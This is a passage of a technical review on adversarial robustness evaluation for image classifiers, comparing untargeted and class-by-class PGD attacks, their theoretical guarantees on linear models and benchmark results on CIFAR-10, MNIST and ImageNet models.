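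Flattening the probabilities does not always help, though. Suppose the differences are instead $z_1 - z_0 = d - 0.8$ and $z_2 - z_0 = -3d - 3.4$, so that only class 1 can win. The margin loss then succeeds from 82.5% of starting points but cross-entropy from only 69%, because the steep slope of class 2 pulls the mixture in the wrong direction. Dividing the logits by 5 reduces cross-entropy's success rate to 14%. Two runs of MultiTargeted again find the error every time.

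Yu and colleagues rescale the logits at every step according to the gap between the two highest. The earlier version of their loss always makes this gap 1, while the new version chooses the factor that minimizes the rounding error in the gradient. Rescaling addresses the vanishing gradients of very confident models, but the gradient is still a mixture in which the classes with the highest logits at the current point have the largest weights.

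### The guarantee for linear models

In the worked example, the logits change in straight lines. Gowal and colleagues prove that the targeted searches succeed in every case of this kind, with any number of classes and input dimensions. Their first theorem assumes three things:

- The logits are linear functions of the input, $z(x') = Wx' + b$.
- The permitted set is convex, meaning that it contains the whole straight line between any two of its points.
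- The attack has at least $C - 1$ restarts, so that every wrong class gets a run.

Under these assumptions, MultiTargeted finds an image with the largest margin loss in the permitted set, so it finds an error whenever the set contains one. The second theorem weakens the first assumption by requiring the logits to be linear only within the permitted set $S(x)$. The network can be nonlinear elsewhere because the attack never leaves this set.

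The proof has three steps.

1. **Each search climbs a flat slope.** Let $w_t$ be the row of $W$ for class $t$. Then $L_t(x') = (w_t - w_y) \cdot x' + b_t - b_y$, and its gradient, $w_t - w_y$, is the same everywhere in the permitted set.
2. **A flat slope over a convex set has no false peaks.** Suppose a search has reached a point $u$, and some other permitted point $v$ has a higher value of $L_t$. The line from $u$ to $v$ lies inside the set, and $L_t$ rises steadily along it. So $u$ is not a local maximum, and the search can still climb from there. Given enough steps of a suitable size, it reaches the highest value of $L_t$ from any start.
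3. **The best of the searches is the best overall.** Each wrong class has had a run, so the attack has found the maximum of every $L_t$. By the exchange of maxima, the largest of these is the maximum of the margin loss, and it is positive exactly when an error exists.

For the $\ell_\infty$ ball, the result of each search has a simple formula. The sign of the gradient never changes, so every pixel value moves in one direction until it reaches its limit. With a budget of 8 levels and steps of 2, that takes at most 8 steps. A lecture by Chan (2020) gives the end point for a two-class linear classifier: each value has moved by the full budget, in the direction set by the sign of its weight. Lecture notes from MIT work out how much a linear function gains from such a move. Applied to a logit difference, the formula is

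$$\max_{\|x' - x\|_\infty \le \epsilon} L_t(x') = L_t(x) + \epsilon \, \|w_t - w_y\|_1,$$

where $\|\cdot\|_1$ is the sum of the absolute values of the weights. (If a pixel value would leave its valid range, it stops there and the gain is smaller.)

In the earlier cat image, the logit for dog is 1 below cat's and the logit for truck is 4 below, and the budget is 8/255. Suppose the classifier is linear, and the sum $\|w_t - w_y\|_1$ is 25 for dog and 150 for truck. The search for dog raises its logit by 0.78 relative to cat's, which leaves it 0.22 below, so the search fails. The search for truck raises its logit by 4.71 relative to cat's, which puts it 0.71 above, so the search succeeds even though truck started further behind. Whether a class is within reach depends on the ratio of its logit gap to how fast the attacker can close it. Attackers can also use this ratio to rank target classes.

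An untargeted attack has no such guarantee, even on a linear model. The margin loss is convex because it is the maximum of several linear functions, and the cross-entropy loss is convex here too. Convexity rules out separate local minima, but the attack maximizes the loss, and a convex function can have several separate peaks at the edge of a convex set. In the example, $d = -1$ and $d = 1$ are both peaks. More random restarts make success more likely, but no fixed number guarantees it.

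The guarantee holds only if the attack is run against every wrong class. An attack that targets nine classes on ImageNet could miss an error in any of the other 990 wrong classes, even on a perfectly linear model. The convexity condition is easier to meet, because the $\ell_\infty$ and $\ell_2$ balls are both convex and remain so after clipping to the valid pixel range. Gowal and colleagues add that the argument also covers models whose logit differences are strictly monotonic. With a single input variable, for example, a difference that rises from one end of the interval to the other has no false peak where the attack could get stuck, even if it doesn't rise in a straight line.

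### Why the highest cross-entropy is not always an error

The theorem concerns the margin and would be false if it guaranteed the largest cross-entropy. A correct prediction can have a higher cross-entropy than an error, as in the earlier example with probabilities of 40% and 45% for the true class. An error can have a loss as low as $\log 2$, or 0.69, whatever the number of classes, while a correct prediction can have a loss of up to $\log C$, which is 2.30 with ten classes and 6.91 with 1,000. The two ranges overlap unless there are only two classes, and the overlap grows with the number of classes.

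Robey and colleagues construct a linear model on which this overlap makes even a perfect optimizer fail. The input has two coordinates, and the logits of the three classes are $-x_2$, $-x_1$ and $x_1$. The original input is $(0, -1)$, with logits of 1, 0 and 0, so the model correctly predicts the first class. The attacker may move the input by a distance of up to 0.8 in any direction.

| Attack | Final input | Final logits | Cross-entropy | Prediction |
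|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exact maximum of cross-entropy | (0, −0.2) | 0.2, 0, 0 | 0.97 | Correct |
| Exact maximum for the third class | (0.57, −0.43) | 0.43, −0.57, 0.57 | 0.92 | Wrong |

Cross-entropy is highest when the attacker uses the whole budget to lower the true-class logit. This leaves the true class at 0.2 and both rivals at 0, so the true class still has the highest logit. A search for the third class instead uses half of the budget, measured in squared distance, to raise that class's logit. The true class then keeps a higher logit and a slightly higher probability than under the first attack, but the third class now exceeds it. A search for the second class works equally well by raising the second class's logit instead.

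In the earlier example, cross-entropy was highest at the error, and the search could miss it because of an unlucky start. Here cross-entropy is highest at a correct prediction, so an attack that keeps only the point with the highest loss will miss the error however many restarts it makes. An attack that checks the prediction at every step might still find the error on the way. Robey and colleagues trace the problem to the use of cross-entropy as an upper bound on the classification error. Lowering the bound also limits the error beneath it, which makes the loss suitable for training, but raising the bound does not guarantee that the error rises. *Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning* (2025) also notes that maximizing such a surrogate can fail to produce an adversarial example "even at optimality".

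### A million random linear classifiers

The examples so far show that untargeted attacks can fail on linear models, but they use numbers chosen to make the attacks fail. Gowal and colleagues measured how often untargeted attacks fail on random linear models. They drew a million linear classifiers with a single input, taking each weight and bias uniformly from between −1 and 1. The original input was 0, and the attacker could move it by up to 1 in either direction. The true class was the one with the largest bias, since it has the highest logit at 0. They then looked at the cases in which the attacker could cause an error.

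With three classes and two restarts, regular PGD found the error in 96.16% of these cases. MultiTargeted finds it in all of them, which follows from the theorem. Regular PGD never failed when both wrong classes were reachable, and it succeeded 92.39% of the time when only one was. Together with the overall rate, this implies that about half of the attackable cases had a single reachable wrong class.

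PGD can't fail when both wrong classes are within reach. Each starts below the true class and can overtake it at one end of the interval. If they overtake it at opposite ends, a run finds an error whichever way it goes. If they overtake it at the same end, both differences increase toward that end, so every run goes there. When only one wrong class is reachable, the other can lead the search to the wrong end, as class 1 did in the worked example.

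Gowal and colleagues repeated the simulation with more classes, always giving untargeted PGD $C - 1$ restarts. The attack became less effective as the number of reachable classes fell. They call a small number of reachable classes the hallmark of a good classifier, which suggests that untargeted PGD is most likely to miss errors on the models whose robustness matters most.

The simulation's percentages are a poor guide to image classifiers. With a single input there are only two ends to choose from, and a random start has a fair chance of being on the right side. An image has thousands of pixel values, and the region from which a run reaches the error could be far smaller or far larger than in the simulation. A trained network's weights also aren't random. The cause of the failures does carry over, because MultiTargeted had the same number of runs and the models had no curvature where it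 could get stuck.

### When the conditions fail

If the permitted set is not convex, the guarantee fails even for linear models. Gowal and colleagues show this with two pictures of a linear classifier with two inputs and three classes. In the first, the best attack lies in one corner of a non-convex permitted set, and regular PGD with the margin loss reaches it from more starting points than MultiTargeted does. In the second, the input is shifted slightly and MultiTargeted succeeds from more starting points, so neither attack is better for all non-convex sets. Such sets occur outside the standard threat models. For example, the rotated versions of a photograph do not form a convex set, because averaging two of them usually gives a double exposure rather than another rotation.

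Curved logits can have the same effect inside a convex set. Return to a single input $d$ between −1 and 1, and suppose the differences follow these straight pieces:

- For class 1, $z_1 - z_0$ falls from −0.5 at $d = -1$ to −1 at $d = 0$, then rises to +0.2 at $d = 1$.
- For class 2, $z_2 - z_0$ rises from −0.4 at $d = -1$ to −0.22 at $d = 0.8$, then falls again.

The classifier wrongly predicts class 1 when $d$ is above about 0.83. The margin loss finds this error from every starting point. From the left, the search moves right as class 2's score rises. At about $d = 0.64$, class 1 becomes the highest-scoring wrong class, and the search follows its score to the end. Targeted searches cannot switch classes. A search for class 1 that starts below 0 moves left and gets stuck at $d = -1$. A search for class 2 stops at $d = 0.8$, where that class's score peaks, just short of the error. With small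 steps and one run per class, the class-by-class attack succeeds only about 54% of the time. PGD+MT includes an additional margin-loss run because of cases like this.

Gowal and colleagues extend their argument to deep networks by considering the set of all logit vectors that the permitted images produce. The last layer of a network is usually linear, and they argue that if this set is convex, the analysis for linear models applies. Taken literally, that condition is too weak. With two classes and the true-class logit fixed at 0, the set of logit vectors is an interval, which is convex no matter how the other logit behaves. If that logit rises and falls several times across the permitted images, gradient ascent can still stop at one of the lower peaks. This cannot happen if the logits are linear across the permitted images, as in the second theorem.

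### How linear trained networks are

No deep network meets the condition exactly, so the theorem's relevance depends on how close trained networks come. Gowal and colleagues tested this by comparing gradients at different points, since a linear logit has the same gradient everywhere. They took ten test images per model, drew 100 random inputs from the permitted set around each, and collected the gradients of each logit in a matrix. Its singular values measure how far the gradients spread along independent directions. For a linear logit, only one singular value is above zero. The faster the values fall after the first, the closer the gradients are to sharing a single direction.

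The values fell off faster for three robust CIFAR-10 models than for the MNIST models. Of the three MNIST models, the smallest was closer to linear than the model by Mądry and colleagues and another of the same size. Contour plots of the logits around one image from each dataset gave the same impression. The attack results also fitted this pattern. With the same number of steps, MultiTargeted did better than regular PGD on the small MNIST model and slightly worse on the two larger ones.

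This evidence is suggestive but incomplete. The singular values show whether a logit's gradients point along the same line, but the logit can rise and fall along that line while its gradients still have only one singular value above zero. The datasets also have very different budgets. Each pixel may change by 0.3 on MNIST, nearly ten times as much as on CIFAR-10, so the logits have much more room to deviate from linearity. The MNIST models might also look nearly linear within a smaller permitted set, but that result would not be evidence about attacks at the usual budget.

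Melamed, Yehudai and Shamir (2024), in *MALT Powers Up Adversarial Attacks*, examined newer and larger models. They distinguish three scales. Over large distances, networks are highly non-linear. Over tiny distances, networks with the common ReLU activation are exactly linear, because each of their units is either switched on or off. The distance to the nearest adversarial example lies in between, and there they expect networks to be almost linear. To check, they moved away from each test image in 100 equal steps and computed how much the gradient had changed in relation to its original size:

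$$\alpha = \frac{\|\nabla N(x_0) - \nabla N(x_0 + v_i)\|}{\|\nabla N(x_0)\|},$$

where $N$ is the network, $x_0$ the original image and $v_i$ the total move after $i$ steps. A linear network would have $\alpha = 0$ throughout.

For robust CIFAR-100 and ImageNet models, $\alpha$ stayed very small in random directions. In the gradient direction, each step changed little, but the changes added up and $\alpha$ became larger. This is less favourable to the theorem because attacks move in gradient directions. Melamed and colleagues take the nearly equal averages for the two datasets as a sign of near-linearity even in adversarial directions, since an ImageNet input has almost 50 times as many values. However, the two measurements are not fully comparable because the ImageNet budget was half as large per value. When they plotted the logits along the path to an adversarial example, the curves closely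 resembled the straight lines predicted from the original image.

They also prove a version of the claim for a simple case. The network has two layers and one output, training changes only the first layer, and all training inputs lie in a low-dimensional flat subspace. When the input moves perpendicular to that subspace, the change in the gradient becomes small relative to the gradient as the input dimension grows, provided that the network is wide enough and the move isn't too long. Earlier work had shown that adversarial examples exist in these directions. The proof does not extend to deep classifiers with many outputs, where the measurements are the only evidence.

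Averages over a test set can also hide the images on which a better search could still change the result. For one ImageNet image that AutoAttack failed to break, Melamed and colleagues found that the logits looked noticeably less linear than in their other examples. They conjecture that networks are less linear in the adversarial directions of hard-to-attack images, and that these images cause the high variance in their measurements. If so, the guarantee is least reliable for the images where a better search matters most.

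## The two attacks compared on the same models

A trained network's logits are only roughly linear, so the theorem for linear models does not determine how much a class-by-class attack gains on such a network. To measure the gain, researchers run both attacks on the same model and test images and compare how many images the model still classifies correctly. Outside MNIST, the class-by-class attack nearly always lowers accuracy further than the untargeted attack, by anything from a fraction of a percentage point to more than 12 points. Much of that variation comes from the choice of untargeted attack.

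### Equal numbers of steps

Gowal and colleagues gave both attacks the same total number of gradient steps per image and tuned the untargeted attack separately for each model. The last column combines untargeted PGD, MultiTargeted and PGD+MT, so an image counts as robust only if none of the three made the model misclassify it.

| Model | Budget | Steps per image | Untargeted PGD | MultiTargeted | Pooled |
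|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, Mądry and colleagues | 8/255 | 180,000 | 44.51% | 44.05% | 44.03% |
| CIFAR-10, TRADES | 0.031 | 180,000 | 53.70% | 53.07% | 53.05% |
| MNIST, Mądry and colleagues | 0.3 | 1,800,000 | 88.21% | 88.43% | 88.18% |

On CIFAR-10, MultiTargeted broke 46 more of the 10,000 test images than untargeted PGD on the first model and 63 more on the second. These differences are small, but untargeted PGD broke at most two images per model that MultiTargeted missed, since pooling the attacks added only two to MultiTargeted's total. If the attacks were equally good and differed only by luck, each would have broken a similar number of images that the other missed.

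Untargeted PGD remained weaker than MultiTargeted even with many more steps. Tuned untargeted PGD with 10 runs of 20 steps reduced the Mądry model's accuracy to 45.18%. Increasing the total from 200 steps to 180,000 lowered accuracy by another 0.67 points, and switching to MultiTargeted at 180,000 steps lowered it by a further 0.46. On the TRADES model, giving the untargeted attack 180 times as many steps lowered accuracy by 0.35 points, while switching to MultiTargeted lowered it by 0.63.

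Tuning made a bigger difference than the choice between the two attacks. The public leaderboard for the TRADES model listed 56.53% accuracy under a 1,000-step attack with standard settings. Gowal and colleagues lowered this to 54.05% with the same total number of steps, split into 20 runs of 50. Comparing MultiTargeted with the leaderboard figure would have shown a gap of 3.46 points, but 2.48 of those points came from tuning rather than from targeting each wrong class.

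Another experiment measured the effect of restarts, using 200-step runs on four CIFAR-10 models. Both attacks again had equal step counts. Untargeted PGD had up to 180 restarts, but adding restarts barely helped it. With only two target classes, MultiTargeted did clearly better on every model except the Mądry one, and a single run per target was more effective than many untargeted restarts.

Gowal and colleagues conclude that for some images very few starting points lead to an error. *MemLoss* (2025) describes a similar plateau on a CIFAR-10 model trained with a variant of TRADES, where more steps or restarts barely lowered robust accuracy, but interprets it as evidence that the attack was near full strength. The plateau alone is consistent with both interpretations. If one start in 10,000 leads to an error, 180 restarts find it less than 2% of the time and 360 restarts less than 4%, so the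 curve looks flat even though the error exists. An evaluator can only distinguish the two cases by running a different attack.

MultiTargeted was also stronger than untargeted PGD on three ImageNet models with a budget of 16/255, once it used two target classes. Untargeted PGD had suggested a difference in robustness between two of these models, a standard network and a variant with added denoising blocks, but they were equally robust under MultiTargeted.

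On MNIST, however, untargeted PGD successfully attacked 22 more images than MultiTargeted. The result depends on the network, as a second test on three MNIST models shows.

| MNIST model | Untargeted PGD, 180,000 steps | MultiTargeted, 180,000 steps | MultiTargeted, 1,620,000 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mądry and colleagues | 88.49% | 88.89% | 88.45% |
| Gowal and colleagues, same size | 91.98% | 92.96% | 92.05% |
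| Gowal and colleagues, smaller | 74.13% | 73.56% | 73.11% |

On the two larger networks, whose logits are further from linear, MultiTargeted needed nine times as many steps to do about as well as untargeted PGD. On the smaller network, MultiTargeted did better from the beginning.

### Auto-PGD with and without targets

Croce and Hein compared many more models. They ran Auto-PGD with the untargeted DLR loss, using five restarts, and with the targeted DLR loss, using one run for each of the nine highest-scoring wrong classes. In the table below, a positive gap means robust accuracy was lower under the targeted attack.

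| Dataset and threat model | Models | Targeted attack stronger | Gap in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, $\ell_\infty$ | 27 | 26 | −1.07 to 12.48 |
| CIFAR-10, $\ell_2$ | 5 | 5 | 0.44 to 2.03 |
| CIFAR-100, $\ell_\infty$ | 2 | 2 | 1.27 to 3.18 |
| ImageNet, $\ell_\infty$ and $\ell_2$ | 2 | 2 | 2.6 to 4.3 |
| MNIST, $\ell_\infty$ | 9 | 2 | −1.41 to 0.38 |

Outside MNIST, the targeted attack was stronger on 35 of 36 models, with a median gap of about 2.5 points. The largest gap was on a CIFAR-10 model by Kim and Wang, where robust accuracy was 48.41% under the untargeted attack and 35.93% under the targeted one. On an ImageNet model, tested on 1,000 images with a budget of 4/255, the figures were 32.0% and 27.7%.

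The one exception was a defence whose outputs jump abruptly as the input changes, so its gradients are a poor guide for either attack. Untargeted Auto-PGD measured 31.27% and targeted Auto-PGD 32.34%, but Square Attack, which uses no gradients, reached 20.44%. Both Auto-PGD figures are so far above the true value that their order is weak evidence of which attack is better.

Seven models had gaps above 5 points, and five of these were defences whose published figures fell by more than 20 points under AutoAttack. A typical adversarially trained CIFAR-10 model had a gap of 1 to 3.5 points. On MNIST, the untargeted attack was stronger on six models and the targeted attack on two, while both reduced the ninth model's accuracy to zero.

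### What computation and loss contribute

Targeted Auto-PGD also had a larger budget, with 900 steps per image against 500 for the untargeted form. Cinà, Pintor and colleagues (2025) warn in *Evaluating the Evaluators* that uneven budgets can bias comparisons between attacks.

Other results from Croce and Hein indicate how much the extra runs could lower robust accuracy. They ran Auto-PGD with cross-entropy once per image as part of AutoAttack, and with five restarts in a separate test of loss functions. On the ten most robust CIFAR-10 models with a budget of 8/255, the four additional runs lowered robust accuracy by only 0.19 to 0.31 points. Going from five runs to nine would probably lower it even less, whereas the gaps between the two attacks on these models ranged from 1.10 to 5.76 points. On the Kim and Wang model, the four additional runs lowered robust accuracy by 1.84 points, far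 less than the 12.48-point gap. The estimate is rough because the test used a different loss from the main comparison, but unequal computation seems to explain only a small part of the gaps.

On the MNIST model by Mądry and colleagues, the same four runs gained 1.17 points. Restarts therefore help much more on that model, and the targeted attack had only one start per class. This fits Gowal and colleagues' equal-step test on MNIST.

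The choice of loss matters more. The DLR loss was the best of the three untargeted losses on average, but not for every model, and a weak untargeted baseline makes the targeted attack look better. Three CIFAR-10 models illustrate the range:

| CIFAR-10 model | Untargeted, cross-entropy | Untargeted, DLR | Targeted, DLR |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mądry and colleagues | 44.56% | 46.03% | 44.28% |
| 106-layer network trained with extra unlabelled data | 59.86% | 62.03% | 56.27% |
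| Kim and Wang | 54.80% | 48.41% | 35.93% |

On the Mądry model, a better untargeted loss removes most of the gap, which is 1.75 points when both attacks use DLR but only 0.28 when the untargeted attack uses cross-entropy. On the 106-layer network, the gap shrinks from 5.76 to 3.59 points. On the Kim and Wang model, DLR was already the best untargeted loss, so the gap stays at 12.48 points.

Comparing targeted Auto-PGD with the best untargeted loss for each model (cross-entropy, margin or DLR) applies the same correction to every model. The targeted attack is then stronger on 34 of the 36 models outside MNIST instead of 35, and the median gap falls from about 2.5 points to about 1.6. The additional exception is the model with very large logits that Croce and Hein used to demonstrate gradient masking. Untargeted Auto-PGD with the margin loss lowered the model's accuracy to about 40.0%, compared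 with 41.16% for the targeted attack.

This comparison favors untargeted PGD, because finding the best of its three losses takes 1,500 steps per image, while the targeted attack takes 900. It could still overstate the gap, because an evaluator who has run all three losses can count an attack on an image as successful if any of them succeeds. This usually gives a lower robust accuracy than the best single loss. Croce and Hein do not report that combined result.

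These results largely explain why Croce and Hein's gaps are larger than those of Gowal and colleagues, who chose the best loss and step size for each model and then gave untargeted PGD 180 restarts of 1,000 steps. Two CIFAR-10 models appear in both comparisons. For the Mądry model, the gap was 0.46 points in the equal-step test and 1.75 with the DLR loss. For TRADES, it was 0.63 and 0.94. The rest of the difference comes from the choice of models, since most models with very large gaps appear only in Croce and Hein's collection.

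The targeted attacks agreed much more closely than the untargeted ones. On the TRADES model, targeted Auto-PGD measured 53.10% with 900 steps per image, and MultiTargeted measured 53.07% with 180,000 steps. Targeting each wrong class therefore seems to require less tuning and computation to get near the lowest figure, at least on models with ten classes.

### The case for a better untargeted attack

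An untargeted run of 100 steps takes a ninth of the compute of nine targeted runs of the same length. If untargeted attacks are weaker because of how their losses select between classes, a better loss might find almost the same errors without the extra runs. This is the main argument against attacking class by class, and it gets stronger as the number of classes grows.

Croce and Hein's results for FAB give it some support. Untargeted FAB moves towards the class boundary that looks closest, rather than towards the class with the highest score. It gained much less from fixed targets than Auto-PGD did. The targeted form was stronger on 29 of 32 models outside MNIST, but the median gap was only about 0.3 points. On the Kim and Wang model, untargeted FAB reached 38.88%, almost 10 points below untargeted Auto-PGD, but it needs too much computation to be practical with many classes.

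Xie, Zheng and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Million-Scale Adversarial Robustness Evaluation With Stronger Individual Attacks*, propose a cheaper remedy, the Probability Margin Attack (PMA). Its loss is the margin between probabilities instead of logits:

$$L_{\text{PM}} = p_m - p_y,$$

where $m$ is the wrong class with the highest probability at the current point. Like the margin loss, it is positive exactly when the classifier makes an error. Unlike the margin loss, it depends on all the logits, because each of them affects the softmax.

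Xie and colleagues show that its gradient is a weighted sum of two others. One is the gradient of the ordinary cross-entropy loss, with weight $p_y$, and the other is the gradient of $\log p_m$, with weight $p_m$. Collecting the terms for each class gives a form that is easier to compare with the losses discussed earlier:

$$\nabla_x L_{\text{PM}} = p_m(1 + p_y - p_m)\,\nabla_x(z_m - z_y) + (p_y - p_m)\sum_{t \neq y, m} p_t\,\nabla_x(z_t - z_y).$$

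The first term pushes towards the leading wrong class, and the second mixes in the others. As the leading wrong class's probability approaches the true class's, $p_y - p_m$ shrinks to zero and the second term disappears, so the attack concentrates on one class near the boundary. For the cat image with logits of 5, 4 and 1, truck has 5% of dog's weight under cross-entropy but only 1.6% under the new loss.

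PMA is a single run of 100 steps with two stages:

1. **Exploration.** For the first 25 steps, the attack uses only half of the loss, either lowering $p_y$ or raising $p_m$. If there are several restarts, it alternates between the two.
2. **Full loss.** For the remaining 75 steps, it raises $p_m - p_y$.

Within each stage, the step size falls smoothly from twice the budget to nearly zero. Splitting the 100 steps among several restarts made the attack weaker. On one CIFAR-10 model, measured robust accuracy rose from 67.72% with one run to 68.18% with five shorter ones.

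The new loss does not prevent an attack from following the wrong class. In the earlier example with three classes and a single input, gradient ascent on $L_{\text{PM}}$ reaches the error from about 33% of starting points, barely more than the 32.5% for the margin loss. Starting with a stage that only lowers $p_y$ raises this to 46%, the same as for cross-entropy, because lowering $p_y$ and raising cross-entropy move the input in the same direction. Whether this happens often in trained networks has to be measured.

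### Results on newer models

Xie and colleagues tested 29 of the most robust models on the RobustBench leaderboard at the time, with perturbation budgets of 8/255 on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 and 4/255 on ImageNet. They also included an attack that alternates between losses during a run, an idea Antoniou, Georgiou and Potamianos published in 2022. The table shows how many percentage points higher robust accuracy was, on average, under each untargeted attack than under AutoAttack.

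| Untargeted attack, 100 steps | CIFAR-10, 10 models | CIFAR-100, 8 models | ImageNet, 11 models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Auto-PGD, cross-entropy | 3.00 | 4.27 | 2.83 |
| Auto-PGD, margin loss | 0.99 | 1.34 | 2.07 |
| Auto-PGD, probability margin | 0.76 | 0.81 | 0.70 |
| PGD with alternating losses | 0.25 | 0.32 | 0.32 |
| PMA | 0.08 | 0.16 | 0.12 |

AutoAttack is a reasonable substitute for a class-by-class attack here, because targeted Auto-PGD finds most of the adversarial examples that AutoAttack finds on ordinary adversarially trained models. On the ten most robust CIFAR-10 models that Croce and Hein tested with a budget of 8/255, robust accuracy was at most 0.24 points lower under the full AutoAttack than under targeted Auto-PGD alone.

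The old untargeted attacks still leave a gap of about 3 to 4 points on these models with cross-entropy, and 1 to 2 with the margin loss. This gap can change a ranking. A classifier that mixes the outputs of different networks ranked first among the ten CIFAR-10 models under Auto-PGD with cross-entropy, at 74.59%, but third under AutoAttack, at 68.06%.

Alternating losses removes most of the gap with the compute of a single run, and PMA removes nearly all of it. PMA came within 0.37 points of AutoAttack on all 29 models. Its figure was slightly lower than AutoAttack's on two of them and the same on a third. In a timing test on one ImageNet model, PMA took 718 seconds, about 3% of AutoAttack's 22,328.

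The comparison is less conclusive for CIFAR-100 and ImageNet than for CIFAR-10. AutoAttack targets only nine classes on those datasets, so coming close to its result doesn't show that an attack comes close to a search over all 99 or 999 wrong classes. PMA is the strongest individual attack in the paper's tables, but the paper reports targeted Auto-PGD, the most important attack to compare it with, only in combination with other attacks.

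PMA alone misses some errors that targeted searches find. When Xie and colleagues added targeted Auto-PGD with the DLR loss to PMA, the pair broke 5 to 52 more images than PMA alone on each of the ten CIFAR-10 models, or about 15 more out of 10,000 on average. Adding PGD with alternating losses instead broke about 8 more on average. They suggest that PMA and the targeted attack explore the most different directions, but the targeted attack had 900 steps and the alternating one only 100, so the extra computation may explain part of the difference.

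The choice of loss for the targeted searches made almost no difference. Each model's robust accuracy under the pair varied by at most 0.06 points across the DLR, margin and probability margin losses. Under untargeted Auto-PGD, the same three losses differed by up to 1.25 points on these models. The small differences in the pairs fit the idea that the loss matters less when the target class is fixed, but they do not prove that the three targeted attacks are equally strong on their own, because PMA had already found most of the errors.

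PMA together with targeted Auto-PGD measured lower robust accuracy than AutoAttack on all 29 models, by 0.02 to 0.15 points, in about a quarter of the time. Xie and colleagues recommend this pair for testing new defences. The pair keeps the class-by-class search and saves computation by using PMA, the better untargeted attack, for the rest of the evaluation.

Because PMA takes little compute, Xie and colleagues could also use it to test models on a million images from Conceptual Captions, a collection of captioned web images, after removing broken links, icons and outliers. These images have no ImageNet labels, so the researchers treated each model's prediction on the unaltered image as the correct answer and measured the share of predictions that the attack failed to change. For five ImageNet models, this share fell from more than 59% on the ImageNet test set to less than 19% on the web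 images. The shares under PMA were 3.56 to 11.86 percentage points lower than under PGD with cross-entropy.

The test shows that the choice of untargeted loss still matters on a very large dataset, but it provides little evidence about target classes. Running AutoAttack on all the images would have taken months, so Xie and colleagues ran it on a random sample of 10,000. AutoAttack's figures were 0.10 to 0.76 points below PMA's. The standard error for a sample of that size is almost 0.4 points, so the difference is hard to interpret unless both attacks were run on the same images. The large drop from one dataset to the other may be partly because many of the web images do not belong to any ImageNet class.

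*Stop Walking in Circles! Bailing Out Early in Projected Gradient Descent* (2025) finds that on ImageNet, PGD with a fixed step size typically comes within 1% of the robust accuracy from RobustBench's ensemble of attacks, and that Auto-PGD often does no better. Xie and colleagues' results agree only when PGD uses a good loss. Across their 11 ImageNet models, robust accuracy under 100-step PGD was always within 1 point of AutoAttack's with the probability margin loss, but at least 2.0 points higher with cross-entropy and at least 1.4 points higher with the margin loss. Differences in models and numbers of steps may explain the rest of the disagreement.

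More robust models have appeared since then. The best CIFAR-10 model that Xie and colleagues tested had 71.10% accuracy under AutoAttack, while the best in Bunzel's 2026 review had 75.28%. A direct comparison on the newer models would need to give targeted Auto-PGD, PMA and alternating losses the same number of steps, and report their results both separately and combined.

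## Choosing which classes to try when there are hundreds

On ImageNet, AutoAttack targets only nine of the 999 wrong classes, the nine with the highest logits. Suppose the permitted changes to a photograph can make the model predict only one wrong class, and that class has the 18th-highest logit. None of the nine targeted searches aims for it. One of them may still find the error by accident, or an untargeted part of AutoAttack may find it, but if neither happens, AutoAttack wrongly counts the image as robust.

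An evaluator who doesn't have enough compute to run a targeted attack on every wrong class has to guess which classes an attack could reach, and the guess must take much less compute than the attacks it replaces.

### Random samples and confident classes

The simplest shortcut is to draw target classes at random. On ImageNet, Carlini and Wagner sampled 100 random targets to estimate how much an image must change to reach the easiest and hardest ones. A random sample can miss the easiest target, so this method tends to make a model look more robust than it is.

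The size of the error depends on how many classes are vulnerable. If an attack can reach only one of the 999 wrong classes, a sample of 100 includes that class 10% of the time, and a sample of nine includes it less than 1% of the time. If ten classes are vulnerable, a sample of 100 has about a 65% chance of including at least one. That chance reaches 90% when 22 classes are vulnerable.

Choosing the wrong classes in which the model is most confident, as AutoAttack does for its nine targets, works better than choosing at random and requires only one forward pass. Tariolle and Yger (2026) measured how much the choice matters in *Opportunistic Target Selection*, using attacks that have access to a model's class probabilities but not its gradients. One of these, SimBA, makes small changes to the image and keeps those that lower the probability of the true class. On an ordinary ImageNet network,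 it succeeded on 43% of 100 images without a target but on only 14% with a random target. For Square Attack with the cross-entropy loss, a random target reduced the success rate from 81% to 53%.

Targeting the runner-up class on the unaltered image worked almost as well as choosing a target during the attack. SimBA succeeded on 79% of images with the runner-up and 80% with a target chosen during the attack, while Square Attack succeeded on 96% with either. Running Square Attack for five steps before choosing the target raised its success rate to 99%, a gain of only three images out of 100.

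Tariolle and Yger, however, found that choosing a target during the attack made no significant difference on two adversarially trained ImageNet networks, tested on 50 images each. On the larger network, the attack on most images either succeeded within 100 steps or had still not succeeded when the budget ran out, so a better target could have changed the result for only a few. Fifty images are also far too few to detect a difference of a fraction of a percentage point.

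### The nearest boundary at every step

A class with a high logit does not necessarily have a decision boundary close to the input, so DeepFool (2016) and untargeted FAB choose targets by estimated distance. According to Melamed and colleagues, both attacks treat the network as linear at each step, which makes the nearest class easy to calculate. They repeat the calculation after each step, so the target can change as the gradients change.

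This flexibility requires a lot of computation and memory when there are many classes. On ImageNet, 100 steps with 1,000 logits take 100,000 gradient computations, about as many as running a separate 100-step search for each wrong class. An ImageNet input has 150,528 values, so the gradients of all 1,000 logits for a single image take up about 600 megabytes at standard precision. Croce and Hein avoided this by giving FAB fixed targets, but they chose those targets by confidence instead of estimated distance.

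### Ranking classes by distance

In MALT (Mesoscopic Almost Linearity Targeting), Melamed and colleagues keep the estimate of distance but calculate it only once, at the original image. "Mesoscopic" refers to the middle of the three distance scales described earlier, where they expect networks to be almost linear.

We derive the score from a linear model with logits $z_i(x) = w_i \cdot x + b_i$. Let $y$ be the true class and $t$ a wrong class.

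1. **The gap.** Class $t$ starts behind by $z_y(x) - z_t(x)$, a positive number.
2. **The speed.** A change $\delta$ to the input reduces the gap by $(w_t - w_y) \cdot \delta$. Among all changes of a given Euclidean length, the one that points along $w_t - w_y$ reduces it most, by $\|w_t - w_y\|_2$ per unit of length.
3. **The distance.** The shortest change that brings class $t$ level with the true class therefore has length

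$$d_t = \frac{z_y(x) - z_t(x)}{\|w_t - w_y\|_2}.$$

The class with the smallest $d_t$ is the nearest, and any change slightly longer than $d_t$ in the right direction causes an error. (The lemma in the original paper leaves out the biases $b_i$ and reverses the sign of the numerator. Taken literally, with all biases at zero, it would select the farthest class. The algorithm uses the full logits, and its scores are $-d_t$, so the highest score belongs to the nearest class.)

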